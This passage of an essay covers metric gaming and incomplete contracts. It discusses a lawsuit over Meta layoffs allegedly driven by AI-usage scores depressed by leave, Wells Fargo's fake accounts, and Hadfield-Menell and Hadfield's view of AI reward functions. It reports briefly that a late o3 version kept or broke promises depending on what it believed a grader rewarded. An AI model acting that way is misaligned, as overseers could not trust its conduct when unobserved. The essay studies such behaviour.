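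Hiding leave records makes deliberate discrimination harder, but it also stops a manager from correcting a rating that leave has lowered. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether AI use affected the ratings. CXM World notes that the declaration does not address this, but Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part* that Meta has denied factoring AI usage into performance reviews. One plaintiff's rating was from the end of 2025, before the year in which Meta had said "AI-driven impact" would become a core expectation, so that policy is a less likely explanation for his rating.

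Doan also says that 13 people in this plaintiff's group who were or had recently been on leave kept their jobs. So leave did not automatically lead to a layoff, but it could still have made one more likely. Testing that would require comparing the layoff rates of people who had taken leave and people who had not.

On July 17, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found that the claims raised serious questions but that the employees had not yet shown irreparable harm, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. He also said that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that on August 24 he said the evidence so far had not persuaded him that they were likely to win. He thought their claims probably belonged in arbitration, where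 they could ask for an independent audit. The audit they want would recalculate the selection scores with leave taken out, which is the right way to test whether the alleged error happened and whether anyone lost a job because of it.

### Questions that separate the cases

Nobody accuses these employees of gaming the metric. But suppose someone in their position had expected the error and set an AI agent to run trivial tasks throughout her leave to keep her score at 80%. This would look like tokenmaxxing, yet 80% would be a better guide to how she works than 43%. The effect of gaming therefore depends on whether the measure was accurate to begin with. If she kept the agent running after she came back, it would only inflate her score.

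Whose goal counts also matters. Her trick served the company's goal if it wanted to know how readily she uses AI, but not if it wanted to control its costs. The law's purpose is also relevant, since American employers may not count protected family or medical leave against an employee.

She would still be deceiving her employer about what the tokens were for. Asking her manager to exclude the 12 weeks would produce the same correction honestly and could help everyone else on leave, whereas her trick would help only her and make the others look worse by comparison. Her trick would mostly harm the company that chose the faulty measure, while a van driver who logs out of a safety app to speed puts strangers at risk. An unfair target is a better excuse for deceiving the employer who set it than for harming someone who had no part in it. Wells Fargo's bankers therefore had a weak claim to be resisting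 an unfair measure when they opened accounts in customers' names, however unreasonable their sales goals were.

Secret resistance is also easier to defend where open objection is dangerous or useless. At the Chinese device company, complaints about the AI quota reached headquarters, which halved the quota. By contrast, a Meta employee alleges that a manager warned him he would be selected for the layoffs if he took medical leave. An employer that punishes people for raising a problem has less reason to complain when they work around it.

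### What contracts leave out

Clearer rules would not prevent all such disputes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that contracts are usually incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. In their example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 seems complete but does not cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop.

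Such contracts work because norms and courts fill the gaps. Suppose a company pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and her contract does not mention the vase in her path. Unlike the robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, she will walk around it. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Her contract in effect contains an unwritten term about the vase, while the robot's reward function contains only what its designers put there. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

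They propose building AI systems that can consult the norms around them, as people do. A fixed rule against breaking things would not be enough, because the boxes might hold medical equipment that patients urgently need. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which can produce too many outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

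Language models have partly closed this gap since 2018, because they learn much about human norms from their training text. But learning a norm does not ensure that a model will follow it. The late version of o3 tended to keep or break its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. The woman carrying boxes, by contrast, has reasons to spare the vase that do not depend on who is counting the boxes.

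Unwritten terms bind both workers and employers. A banker cannot defend opening a fake account by pointing out that the sales plan did not forbid it, because honest dealing is part of the job even if no one wrote it down. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a worker need not finish the job if the employer locks her out. By the same reasoning, a pick rate could carry an unwritten condition that a careful person can reach it without getting hurt, though a court might not agree.

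The argument also does not make the employer's goal the standard for judging a worker. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system misaligned when it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans, including others whom its behaviour affects. A pick rate affects pickers, so by that definition a rate that injures them is itself misaligned, even if every order goes out on time. A worker has goals of her own and agrees to serve the employer's for only part of the day, so calling her misaligned with her employer, even if accurate, is not in itself a criticism.

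Norms and courts also provide uneven support. Colleagues' norms can encourage misconduct, as they did in Wells Fargo branches where managers promoted it. Like most American workers, Meta's employees have agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration rather than in court. Christine Webber, a lawyer quoted by Wiessner, says that an employee who proves in arbitration that a system discriminates has no way to share that information with colleagues. The next employee whose score falls during leave may therefore have to prove the discrimination again.
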